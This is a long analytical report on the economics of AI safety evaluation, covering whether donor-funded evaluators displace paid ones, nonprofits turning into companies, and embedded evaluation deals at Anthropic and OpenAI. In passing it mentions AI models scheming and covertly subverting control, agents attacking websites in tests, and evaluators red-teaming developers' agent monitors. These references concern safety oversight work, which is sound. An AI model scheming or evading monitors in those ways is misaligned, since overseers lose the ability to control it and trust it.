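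More recent demand comes partly from other businesses. techUK says that investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and that some buyers of AI treat good governance as a contractual obligation. techUK represents companies that sell assurance and gives no figures, so it's hard to know how common these practices are.

Research may still have influenced the people who make these demands. A company worried about its reputation may have learned from a published study how its chatbot could embarrass it. McNerney's office says SB 813 puts into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI. If lawmakers wouldn't have acted without that kind of advice, removing the research from the example would also remove many of the buyers who were responding to the law.

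California lawmakers had already included testing requirements in bills in 2025, before AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability in 2026. After the attacks, the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluations. The attacks may have helped the auditor bills pass, but the timing suggests that incidents weren't the original reason legislators took up the idea.

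A survey could separate these causes better by asking new customers when they first considered buying a test and what had changed. Researchers could also compare industries that face the same AI risks under different laws. If sales rise only where the law changes, free research alone is probably not enough to raise them.

### Whether evaluations delay regulation

Free evaluations might also reduce future demand by making strict laws less likely. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations are of little use unless governments require them and act on the results. The adviser says that organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute "crowd out effort at passing such regulations".

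According to the essay, Apollo's plan for how its work would reduce risk assumed that regulations would require independent audits and a response to worrying results. The author says no such regulation exists and knows of no outside evaluation that forced a company to delay or restrict a model. Money and talented people have therefore gone into tests that companies can ignore, when they could have gone into campaigning for rules.

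The author also objects that evaluators let development continue unless someone finds a dangerous ability. The author argues that if experts think AI might cause human extinction, the developer should have to show that its work is safe. The UK institute says its tests can't establish that a system is safe, so a model that passes may still be dangerous.

One commenter replies that relevant laws do exist, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators often helped get them passed. Another argues that lawmakers find it easier to regulate when organizations can already do the testing, because they then only have to make a voluntary practice compulsory. The EU Code supports this argument. It makes an exception for developers who can't find an evaluator, so its requirement has little force without qualified people.

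A third commenter thinks the essay overstates its case but shares part of the concern. Telling a politician that today's model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe may be accurate but still leave them less worried about AI than they should be.

California's new laws offer some evidence for each side. Years of voluntary evaluation didn't stop the state from legislating, and legislators built on evaluators' expertise. But the laws regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one or act on its findings, which is close to the outcome the essay warns about. This doesn't show that evaluations weakened the laws, because a stricter bill might have failed completely.

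How much is displaced depends on what evaluators and their donors would otherwise do. Most engineers who test models would probably not become lobbyists if their jobs disappeared. Their funding is easier to redirect, since a foundation can pay campaigners with the same money. The essay recommends that donors support ControlAI instead, but gives no evidence of how many would have done so without evaluators to fund.

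## When grant-funded groups become companies

Some groups start on donations and later become companies that sell what they have learned to make. A grant can make this possible by paying for early research that investors consider too risky.

Suppose a prototype costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, investors can expect to earn $4 million from the resulting company after all later costs. Their expected return is only $800,000, so they won't pay for the prototype. If a donor pays and the prototype works, most of the risk is gone and investors will fund the rest.

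The grant is worthwhile if enough other people benefit. If a successful company would be worth $4 million to investors and another $3 million to its customers and the public, a 20% chance of success gives an expected benefit of $1.4 million, which is more than the prototype costs. But if the chance of success were 30%, investors would expect to earn $1.2 million and would pay for the prototype themselves, so the grant would only displace their money.

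### Grants to small energy firms

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) tested which of these happens when the US Department of Energy gives grants to small firms. Investors often avoid small clean-energy firms because their products take a long time and a lot of money to develop, according to NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*.

The department's Small Business Innovation Research program gives grants in two phases. In 2013, a Phase 1 grant paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Firms that made progress could apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years. The government took no shares in the firms.

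Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), describes how officials choose the winners. They rank the applicants in each competition, about 11 on average, without knowing how many will win. A separate office then sets the cutoff, usually after the first or second firm. Howell could therefore compare firms that narrowly won with similar firms that narrowly lost.

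*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the study, estimated that a Phase 1 grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The 2019 report found that a grant also increased a firm's employment by about 19% and its revenue by about 15%. The effects were larger for younger firms and, according to the published study, for firms that were short of money.

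Howell concludes that firms benefit from grants because the money lets them show that their technology works. ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, suggests that a grant could also attract investors by acting as a mark of quality, but Howell finds that this probably isn't the explanation. Howell's explanation is more encouraging for donors, because a working prototype gives investors something new to invest in, while a mark of quality might only lead them to choose one firm over another.

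Phase 2 grants were up to seven times as large as Phase 1 grants but had much less effect. They led to more patents, but Howell found no significant effect on revenue or employment. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell attributes this partly to who applied. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners didn't apply for Phase 2, and a disproportionate number of them had raised venture capital. The rules discouraged venture-backed firms by requiring applicants to keep the same business strategy and excluding firms mostly owned by investors.

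The grants also seemed to displace private investment in larger firms that had won many of them. For AI safety, this suggests that a first grant to a new group is more likely to create a company than a fifth grant to an established one. But the energy firms were already businesses hoping to sell something, while many AI safety groups have no plans to do so. A software prototype is also usually cheaper to build than a new kind of solar panel, so investors may be more willing to fund one without a grant.

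### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It began in May 2023 as a project of a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts donations on a project's behalf. Its funders included Coefficient Giving. The *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) still invited donations.

On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It had tested OpenAI's o1 model before the model's release and, according to *About Apollo*, ran evaluations for all the major AI developers in 2025. Apollo said that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Funders had some warning, because Apollo had said publicly in 2023 that it might convert.

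The new company first had to acquire the intellectual property that donors had paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the company paid the nonprofit that amount. If the research was worth $2 million, for example, transferring it for free would have been a $2 million gift from donors to the company's investors. The payment gave the nonprofit money to spend on its mission, perhaps by supporting other work on evaluations. But the company probably still benefited for free from Apollo's reputation and its staff's experience, which also came from years of donor-funded work.

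Apollo then raised a seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares, led by the venture firm 50Y. Apollo named its investors but not the amount raised. It set up a product team separate from its researchers, and donors continued to fund part of its governance work and research.

To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to hold the seat. The other two directors can outvote the mission director, though, unless the seat carries special powers. Apollo plans to add a second mission director if the board grows to six.

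The legal form may not protect the mission much either. Weiss (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, doubts the claimed advantages of alternative types of company and argues that investors can often get around limits on profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and then created a subsidiary with capped profits to raise money, but PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* reports that changing the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation removed the cap.

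Apollo has continued to do research since becoming a company. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* describes a shift from testing current models toward understanding how scheming might arise in future ones, a change that a company seeking short-term sales would be unlikely to make. In November 2026, Apollo was also preparing to assess models from inside OpenAI.

Apollo Research's commercial product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code and blocks dangerous actions such as leaking a password. According to *Watcher is now self-serve*, Apollo offers it free and asks teams that want to run it on their own systems to get in touch. Apollo hasn't published a price or revenue for Watcher, so it's too early to say that the grants Apollo received led to a successful business.

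### Arena and Luthien

Arena is a clearer commercial success. It began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. Visitors to its website choose between answers from two anonymous models, and Arena uses these votes to rank the models. It became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month.

Arena kept its public leaderboard free and began selling evaluations in September 2025. AI developers and other businesses pay for detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. This paid service depends on votes collected through the free website.

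Arena's annualized revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue could fall faster than subscription income. In October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $3.1 billion.

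Arena grew from a free academic project into a large evaluation company, but it's less clear evidence that a safety project could do the same. Arena built its business on measuring users' preferences, and a model that users prefer can still be dangerous. Arena did release an Alignment Index in October to measure how models depart from human values in real use. It's also unclear how much of Arena's early work depended on grants.

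Luthien had more typical safety funding. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, built software to limit the damage a misbehaving coding assistant could do, hoping to learn lessons that would help control more dangerous systems. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided $150,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided another $30,000. Dhyani warned that the software might take too much of users' time and money, or that what he learned from it might not apply to high-stakes uses.

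Luthien became a public benefit corporation in early 2026, partly because it had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up accelerator that accepted only for-profit companies. Luthien also complained that grants moved more slowly than the market it hoped to influence, and that it was still waiting for the IRS to approve its charitable status. The founders had assigned their intellectual property to the company from the start, so it didn't need to buy it from a nonprofit. Its charter allows for a mission director, but the company postponed appointing one.

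Luthien's founder still needed donations after it became a company. By late 2026, Dhyani was describing Luthien as previous work and running a new project, Separatrix, which had raised about $205,000 in donations on the charitable funding site Manifund. The profile doesn't cover what happened to the company.

| Group | Origin | Became a company | Known investment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
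| Apollo Research | Donor-funded nonprofit project | January 2026 | Seed round, amount not announced | Research, evaluations and a free monitoring tool |
| Arena | University project | April 2025 | $450 million | Free leaderboard and paid evaluations, with over $100 million in annualized revenue |
| Luthien | Donor-funded start-up | Early 2026 | Accelerator support, amount unknown | Founder now running a donor-funded project |

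These three cases can't show how often grants lead to companies, because projects that close are much harder to find than ones that raise millions. They also can't show which companies would have started without a grant. In Howell's study, about 19 of every 100 winners later raised venture capital, but about 10 of those 19 would have done so without the grant. At $150,000 each, 100 grants would cost $15 million, or about $1.7 million for each of the nine additional firms that raised venture capital.

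### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive makes a general argument for this kind of company (Hobbhahn, 2026). Hobbhahn defines a safety product as one that is profitable and makes AGI (artificial general intelligence) meaningfully safer. He uses AGI to mean AI that could run research projects that would take a human expert six months or more.

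Hobbhahn expects customers to provide useful feedback. A good monitor might help both a company that wants to stop its coding agent from deleting a database and an AI developer whose model is scheming. The company's problem is much less serious but happens more often, so the people building the monitor can find out sooner whether it works. This argument depends on future AI resembling current systems, and Hobbhahn says that anyone who doubts it will should reject the argument for safety products.

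Safety work may also need more money than donors can easily provide. Hobbhahn predicts that an organization could spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that venture capitalists usually provide money faster than philanthropists. Hobbhahn puts security at 5–10% of businesses' IT budgets. If businesses come to spend the same share of their AI budgets on safety, the market could support very large companies.

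If so, Hobbhahn thinks ordinary companies would eventually build these products without help from people who care about extreme risks, but would be years late. They would also lack experts, since most people who understand the risks work at nonprofits or leading AI companies. And they would tend to respond to failures that had already happened, which is a poor approach to a catastrophe that has to be prevented the first time.

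The argument about experts seems weaker than the one about timing. A company can hire people from nonprofits if it pays enough, as the large AI developers already do. But it will hire them only once it expects enough sales, and by then it may be too late to develop a product that takes years of research.

Hobbhahn doesn't recommend companies for all safety work. Theoretical research has no obvious customers, and most governance work would be hard to turn into a product. Other research might support a small consultancy but not a business big enough to interest investors. Donors would still need to pay for much of this work.

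### When customers want something else

The main objection is that customers may not want what would most reduce extreme risks. Hobbhahn calls this getting "pulled sideways". An organization might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that the developers pay more for tests of general ability or environments for training better models. Another might build a monitor for dangerous agents and end up selling businesses a tool for improving their customer service.

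Arena's customers show how strong this demand is. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that Arena competes for the same money as companies that supply human feedback for training models. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* says developers want advice on how to improve their models. A safety evaluator with similar skills could earn money the same way, although Arena didn't abandon a safety mission to serve these customers.

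Hobbhahn replies that mission-driven founders are more likely to resist, and that safety products are worth building only where profit and safety align. Founders have to judge where that is, and Hobbhahn admits to worrying about motivated reasoning, because a founder can nearly always argue that a profitable distraction will help safety later, perhaps by paying for more research.

One commenter on the essay thinks the distraction is a good strategy. Successful start-ups often change products several times, so a founder could sell whatever customers want and return to safety a year later with more money and staff. This might work, but new investors and employees may not want to leave a profitable business for a less profitable one. Donations for specific research give Apollo some protection from this pressure, because its researchers don't depend entirely on sales.

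A different objection applies even if the product works as intended. If monitors make AI agents more reliable, businesses may use more agents, and AI developers may earn more money to build powerful models. A commenter who was considering building monitors asked whether people would use AI less if nobody made it safer.

If accidents rise in proportion to use, a monitor that prevents half of all accidents per task increases the total only if use more than doubles. For a monitor that prevents 90%, use would have to grow more than tenfold. Most safety improvements that businesses would pay for probably reduce total accidents by this calculation, but it leaves out the risk that higher profits will speed up the development of more dangerous models.

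Someone replying from Apollo's side accepted that monitors could make AI more useful but said they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at AI companies work on full-time. The commenter answered that better monitors could still make those companies more profitable. That seems right, although one small firm's monitor is unlikely to affect investment in AI much.

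The monitor's effect on accidents would be small for the same reason, unless other firms copied its methods or researchers learned from its data. The commenter suggested that monitors could find many realistic examples of misbehavior, which researchers badly need. But the company might not be able to publish those examples, because they might contain a customer's private code. So when a nonprofit becomes a company, some of what it learns may stop being a public good.

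### The rival who never had a grant

A company that starts with donor-funded research has an advantage over one whose founders paid for everything themselves, and this could keep the self-funded company out of the market. But investors could also take the first company's sales as evidence that there are customers to compete for.

The entry model can show both effects. As before, a firm has a fixed cost of 150 (in thousands of dollars) and would earn 250 from 100 buyers without competitors. Suppose competition between two firms lowers prices, so they earn a combined 200 for every 100 buyers and split it evenly. With 100 buyers, a second firm would earn only 100 and stay out. With 200 buyers, it would earn 200 and enter.

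If everyone knows there are 100 buyers, a firm would enter without a grant, so giving a grant to a different firm only changes which one serves the market. But suppose there are 200 buyers and investors think there is only a 25% chance that the market exists. A firm acting alone would expect to earn a quarter of 500, or 125, so nobody would enter. A grant-funded company could attract a rival by showing that the demand exists.

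| Market | Firms without a grant | Firms if a grant starts one company |
|---|---|---|
| 100 buyers, known to everyone | 1 | 1 |
| 200 buyers, known to everyone | 2 | 2 |
| 200 buyers, but investors see only a 25% chance of any | 0 | 2 |

A head start therefore does the most good when demand is uncertain but turns out to be large. It harms rivals most when investors already believe in the market but there is room for only one firm.

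The market for monitoring AI agents doesn't look like that second kind. Fortune (2026) reported in May that White Circle, a Paris company that checks the inputs and outputs of businesses' AI models, had raised $11 million in total. In October, *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a New York start-up whose tools record and block risky actions by coding agents, much as Watcher does. Apollo's head start didn't stop investors from backing either company.

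Apollo did not necessarily encourage these firms. White Circle's founder became interested in the problem after finding ways to make models misbehave and testing models privately for AI companies. The firms could still lose customers because Watcher is free, and donors may be helping to keep it free, since they fund some of Apollo's research and Watcher builds on that research.

Arena's rivals have had mixed results. Yupp, which also asked the public to compare models, raised $33 million but shut down in March 2026. Arena's popularity may have made it hard for Yupp to attract voters, but many start-ups fail without such a strong competitor. Design Arena, another rival, has done much better. It announced a seed round of only $7.9 million in August 2026, but Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue had reached $60 million in July. Like Arena, it offers a free website and sells evaluations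 to AI developers, and it may have learned from Arena that developers would pay for them.

Howell's results can't show how grants affect rivals. If an investor chose a grant winner over a loser in the same competition, comparing the two would count both the winner's gain and the loser's loss as benefits of the grant. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, which studied grants from the same department, is more encouraging. It estimated that for every patent by a grant recipient, spillovers led others to produce three more. Those others could include competitors, although more patents don't necessarily mean more companies.

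### Grants that can become investments

A group may not know at first whether anyone will pay for its work. Hobbhahn suggests funding about six months of exploration before the group has to choose between becoming a nonprofit or a company. The money would count as a donation if it becomes a nonprofit, or convert into shares if it becomes a public benefit corporation.

For example, suppose a funder gives $200,000 to each of ten groups. One becomes a company with a valuation of $4 million, so the funder gets 5% of its shares. If the company is later worth $50 million and the funder still owns 5%, its stake is worth $2.5 million, more than it spent on all ten groups. If only one group in twenty succeeds, the funder spends $4 million and recovers $2.5 million. Its average net cost per group is then $75,000, much less than the $200,000 grant.

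A funder that gets shares only if a group becomes a company also has a reason to recommend that choice, even for research that would be better as a public good. Letting the group decide would help, as long as its next funding doesn't depend on pleasing the same funder.

Hobbhahn says existing programs, including Seldon Lab, come close to this arrangement. But Luthien had to choose a for-profit structure to take part, whereas the proposal is meant to postpone that choice.

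Funders could also learn from the rules that made Phase 2 energy grants less effective. A condition that stops a group from changing its plans may drive away the founders most responsive to customers. Howell and colleagues found a similar problem in US Air Force grants for small firms. Winning a competition that let firms propose their own ideas increased later venture capital, while winning one for a narrowly specified technology had no measurable effect. A funder might therefore do better to ask for ways to make AI agents safer than to request a particular monitor.

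Six months may also be too short. Apollo took more than two and a half years to become a company, and by then a six-month exploratory grant would already have counted as a donation. Founders could delay converting until the period ended to avoid giving up shares. A contract that still applied if the group converted several years later would avoid this problem and give donors a share in the company as well as payment for its intellectual property.

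## Who assesses frontier models and who pays them

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and nobody outside them can examine an unreleased model without their permission. Some evaluators with access are nonprofits that work for free, and others are businesses that charge. A donor-funded evaluator is most likely to take work from a paid one in this market, because both depend on the same few clients.

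In the entry model, the free service is assumed to be worse than the paid one, but a free assessment of a frontier model may be better than a paid one on independence. A developer that brings in an outside assessor usually wants other people to believe the result, and they are more likely to believe an assessor the developer didn't pay.

### What independence is worth

Suppose outsiders think a new model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden problem. An evaluator would find such a problem 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If outsiders expect the evaluator to publish everything it finds, a clean report lowers their estimate to about 5%. If they expect it to withhold half of what it finds to avoid losing its client, the same report lowers their estimate only to about 13%.

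More generally, let π be the chance of a problem before the assessment, *d* the chance that the evaluator finds it, and *k* the chance that the evaluator then hides it. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is

π(1 − *d*(1 − *k*)) / (1 − π*d*(1 − *k*))

| Evaluator | Chance of finding a problem | Chance of hiding it | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20% |
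| Thorough and independent | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Thorough, but readers doubt its independence | 80% | 50% | 13% |
| Very thorough, but readers doubt its independence | 95% | 50% | 12% |
| Independent, with little time or access | 50% | 0% | 11% |

Free and paid assessments are close substitutes when a developer wants help fixing its model, but much poorer ones when it wants to reassure a government or the public. The developer's engineers hear about the problems an evaluator finds whether or not anyone publishes them, so they would much prefer an evaluator that finds 95% of problems to one that finds half. Outsiders learn only about the published problems, so an evaluator that finds 95% and hides half of what it finds is about as useful to them as an independent one that finds only half.

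Only readers' beliefs about *k* matter here. A paid evaluator that has never hidden anything still can't reassure readers much if they assume it would hide something.

Readers have some reason to be suspicious of assessments that developers pay for. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If publishing a serious problem makes it 30 percentage points more likely to lose the contract at once, publishing costs it $1.5 million in expected profit. It would also have few other clients to turn to, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

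### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested how much these incentives matter in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that changed these rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

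For these factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was about 59%. Under the new rules, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

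The factories responded by polluting less. Their emissions fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

Duflo and colleagues changed several rules together, so their main comparison doesn't show what pooled payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may explain much of the effect, and those would be hard to copy in AI. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests companies report.

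A regulator could also penalize the factories. An honest report about an AI model may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it.

### METR's free assessments

METR tries to avoid the incentive problem by not charging. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from those companies' employees or at their direction. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

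METR is a well-funded supplier of free assessments. Its *Updates* report that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research.

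METR does accept a large amount of free model use from developers. If a company withdrew it, METR could replace some of it with donations, but no donation would buy access to an unreleased model. Losing that access could also make METR less attractive to donors. Declining payment therefore removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still has a reason to do so because it needs access.

Well before the agreements of 2026, someone writing for METR said in an online discussion of Anthropic's use of outside evaluators that METR didn't want to discourage competitors or "camp the space". The commenter added that METR had too few staff to promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but described the companies' reluctance to share access and information as the bigger obstacle.

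We can't tell from that comment whether METR deterred anyone, since potential competitors respond more to what METR does than to what it intends. But the comment suggests that METR can limit the damage by not overstating its work. METR described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits. An investor who heard that METR already audited every large developer would have had less reason to back a rival.

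### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting company, on embedded evaluation. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

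Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area, an average of at least $200 million a year. Anthropic's annual share alone would be more than twice the UK AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26. Some of it may not pay for assessments of Claude, because building capacity probably includes training people and developing tools.

Anthropic will pay its independent evaluator directly, but it doesn't think this is the right arrangement. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said the money should come from pooled or government sources and that neither exists yet.

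Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so a report that damaged Anthropic could disrupt software that Accenture's staff and clients rely on.

Accenture's size might protect it from this pressure. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only around 0.3% of that. But the managers responsible for a contract may depend on it far more than their company does. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. This was well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, yet Andersen still approved accounts that hid Enron's losses.

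Judging by the agreement, price probably matters less here than in most of the markets discussed so far, where a free product wins customers because it saves them money. A developer prepared to spend $200 million a year on evaluation has little need to save the cost of one assessment. If it chooses METR over a paid company, it probably does so for METR's skills or reputation.

### Who pays under the new agreements

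Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with the AI company Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Who pays the evaluator |
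|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Attacks on models, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Anthropic |
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff assessing risks from inside the company | METR's donors |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Independent evaluation | Unclear |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a planned test of its monitoring | METR's donors |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models covertly subvert control | Unclear |
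| Transluce | OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unclear |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Unclear |

OpenAI probably offered to pay all four of its assessors. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers every outside assessor compensation, as money, free model use or both, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. If that policy still applies, METR works for free by choice, and OpenAI would have paid it.

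An evaluator that takes no fee can still receive support in kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided METR's team with equipment and workspace.

Goodfire's agreement looks the most like ordinary paid work, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it seems a lot like contract work. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. By the reasoning above, payment from OpenAI would do little harm here, because the researchers want Goodfire to find problems and don't need to convince anyone else.

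Apollo and Transluce both plan to tell the public more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes studying whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone would notice. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to give OpenAI and the public independent findings on how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behavior. Although Apollo is now a company and Transluce is a nonprofit, their agreements resemble each other more than either resembles Goodfire's.

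### What evaluators can publish

Publication terms can matter as much as who pays. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing. For the new pilot, Apollo says OpenAI can request removals to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

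OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that donor funding doesn't give an evaluator control over the evidence. In October, METR published a short review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed the review under an earlier agreement but removed nothing.

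The following month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on much deeper access and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

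Anthropic removed more from the November report, whose evaluators had greater access, than from the October review. This is probably because the October review relied only on a document Anthropic had written, while the November report drew on information the company had never intended to share. Readers of the November report have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, which makes METR's independence more valuable.

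OpenAI's 2025 terms also favored free suppliers by allowing assessors to reuse their work for research and publication, with approval, but not commercially. Suppose a company spends $600,000 developing a test while assessing one of OpenAI's models. If it could sell the test to three developers for $250,000 each, it would make a profit of $150,000. If it could sell the test only to OpenAI, it would have to charge $600,000 to break even. A nonprofit that planned to give the test away would lose much less from the restriction.

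### Whether free assessments held back paid ones

METR's free work clearly didn't make Anthropic unwilling to pay. Anthropic had been receiving METR's reviews for about a year when it announced the agreement with Accenture, and less than a month later it announced much deeper access for METR. OpenAI was also offering to pay its assessors while METR tested its models for free.

Free assessments could still have delayed a market for paid ones. In 2024 or 2025 a developer could point to METR when anyone asked about outside testing, and a single review by a respected nonprofit may have satisfied most critics. A start-up offering a second review would then have found few buyers. In its comment about competitors, METR also said it feared "safety-washing" by giving people the false impression that it officially oversaw the companies and would warn the public of anything alarming.

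Limited access is a better explanation for the delay, though. If developers wouldn't show METR enough to do a proper evaluation, a paid company would have had the same trouble and would have needed to recover its costs while it waited. The developers gave more access in September 2026, after a series of incidents involving their models, and Anthropic says that companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in an accord with the White House. Neither event had much to do with the supply of free assessments, which was growing at the time.

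There is more direct evidence that free work helped lead to paid work. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, he gave METR as the example. Years earlier, METR had suggested in a comment that one of its employees could work inside a developer to observe the developer's processes. It then tried a limited version in early 2026, when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. Anthropic hired Accenture for a role that METR had already helped define.

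Apollo's history is similar. While it was still a nonprofit, it began joint research into whether training can stop models from scheming. Its pilot at OpenAI builds on that research.

None of this shows how much the developers would have spent on evaluations without METR or Apollo. Companies facing public anger over AI incidents might have hired Accenture anyway and worked out the details later. The free work probably influenced what paid evaluators do more than whether developers budget for them.

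Free and paid evaluators may also do different work. Anthropic says Accenture will bring its understanding of how businesses use AI, while METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their models. Cotra doubts that outsiders are ready to audit companies' safety claims in this area, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. If so, evaluators first need to do research that a client looking for a quick answer may not want to buy.

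That division is only partial, because Accenture will assess alignment too. The overlap would be clearer if Anthropic had to choose between evaluators, for example if its staff had time to answer questions from only one embedded team. So far Anthropic has added evaluators without dropping any, and OpenAI's pilot includes companies as well as nonprofits. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a free evaluator takes the only available place.

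Commercial work could also crowd out donor-funded work. A donor who reads about Accenture's billion dollars may decide that METR no longer needs help. METR would then lose donations because of a paid competitor, even though the two have different incentives and answer partly different questions. Accenture could also hire away METR's staff, since few people can do this work.

### Ties among evaluators, donors and developers

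Free assessments have an advantage over paid ones only if people believe that donor-funded evaluators are independent. Several critics don't.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps connections among AI companies, charities and the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for new evaluators, and staff move among all three. The chief executive of one member organization had previously worked at OpenAI, at a research center with funding from effective altruists, and at Longview Philanthropy. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors pay for much of AI safety.)

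METR has connections of this kind. Its supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models, so it isn't obvious which way this connection would influence METR.

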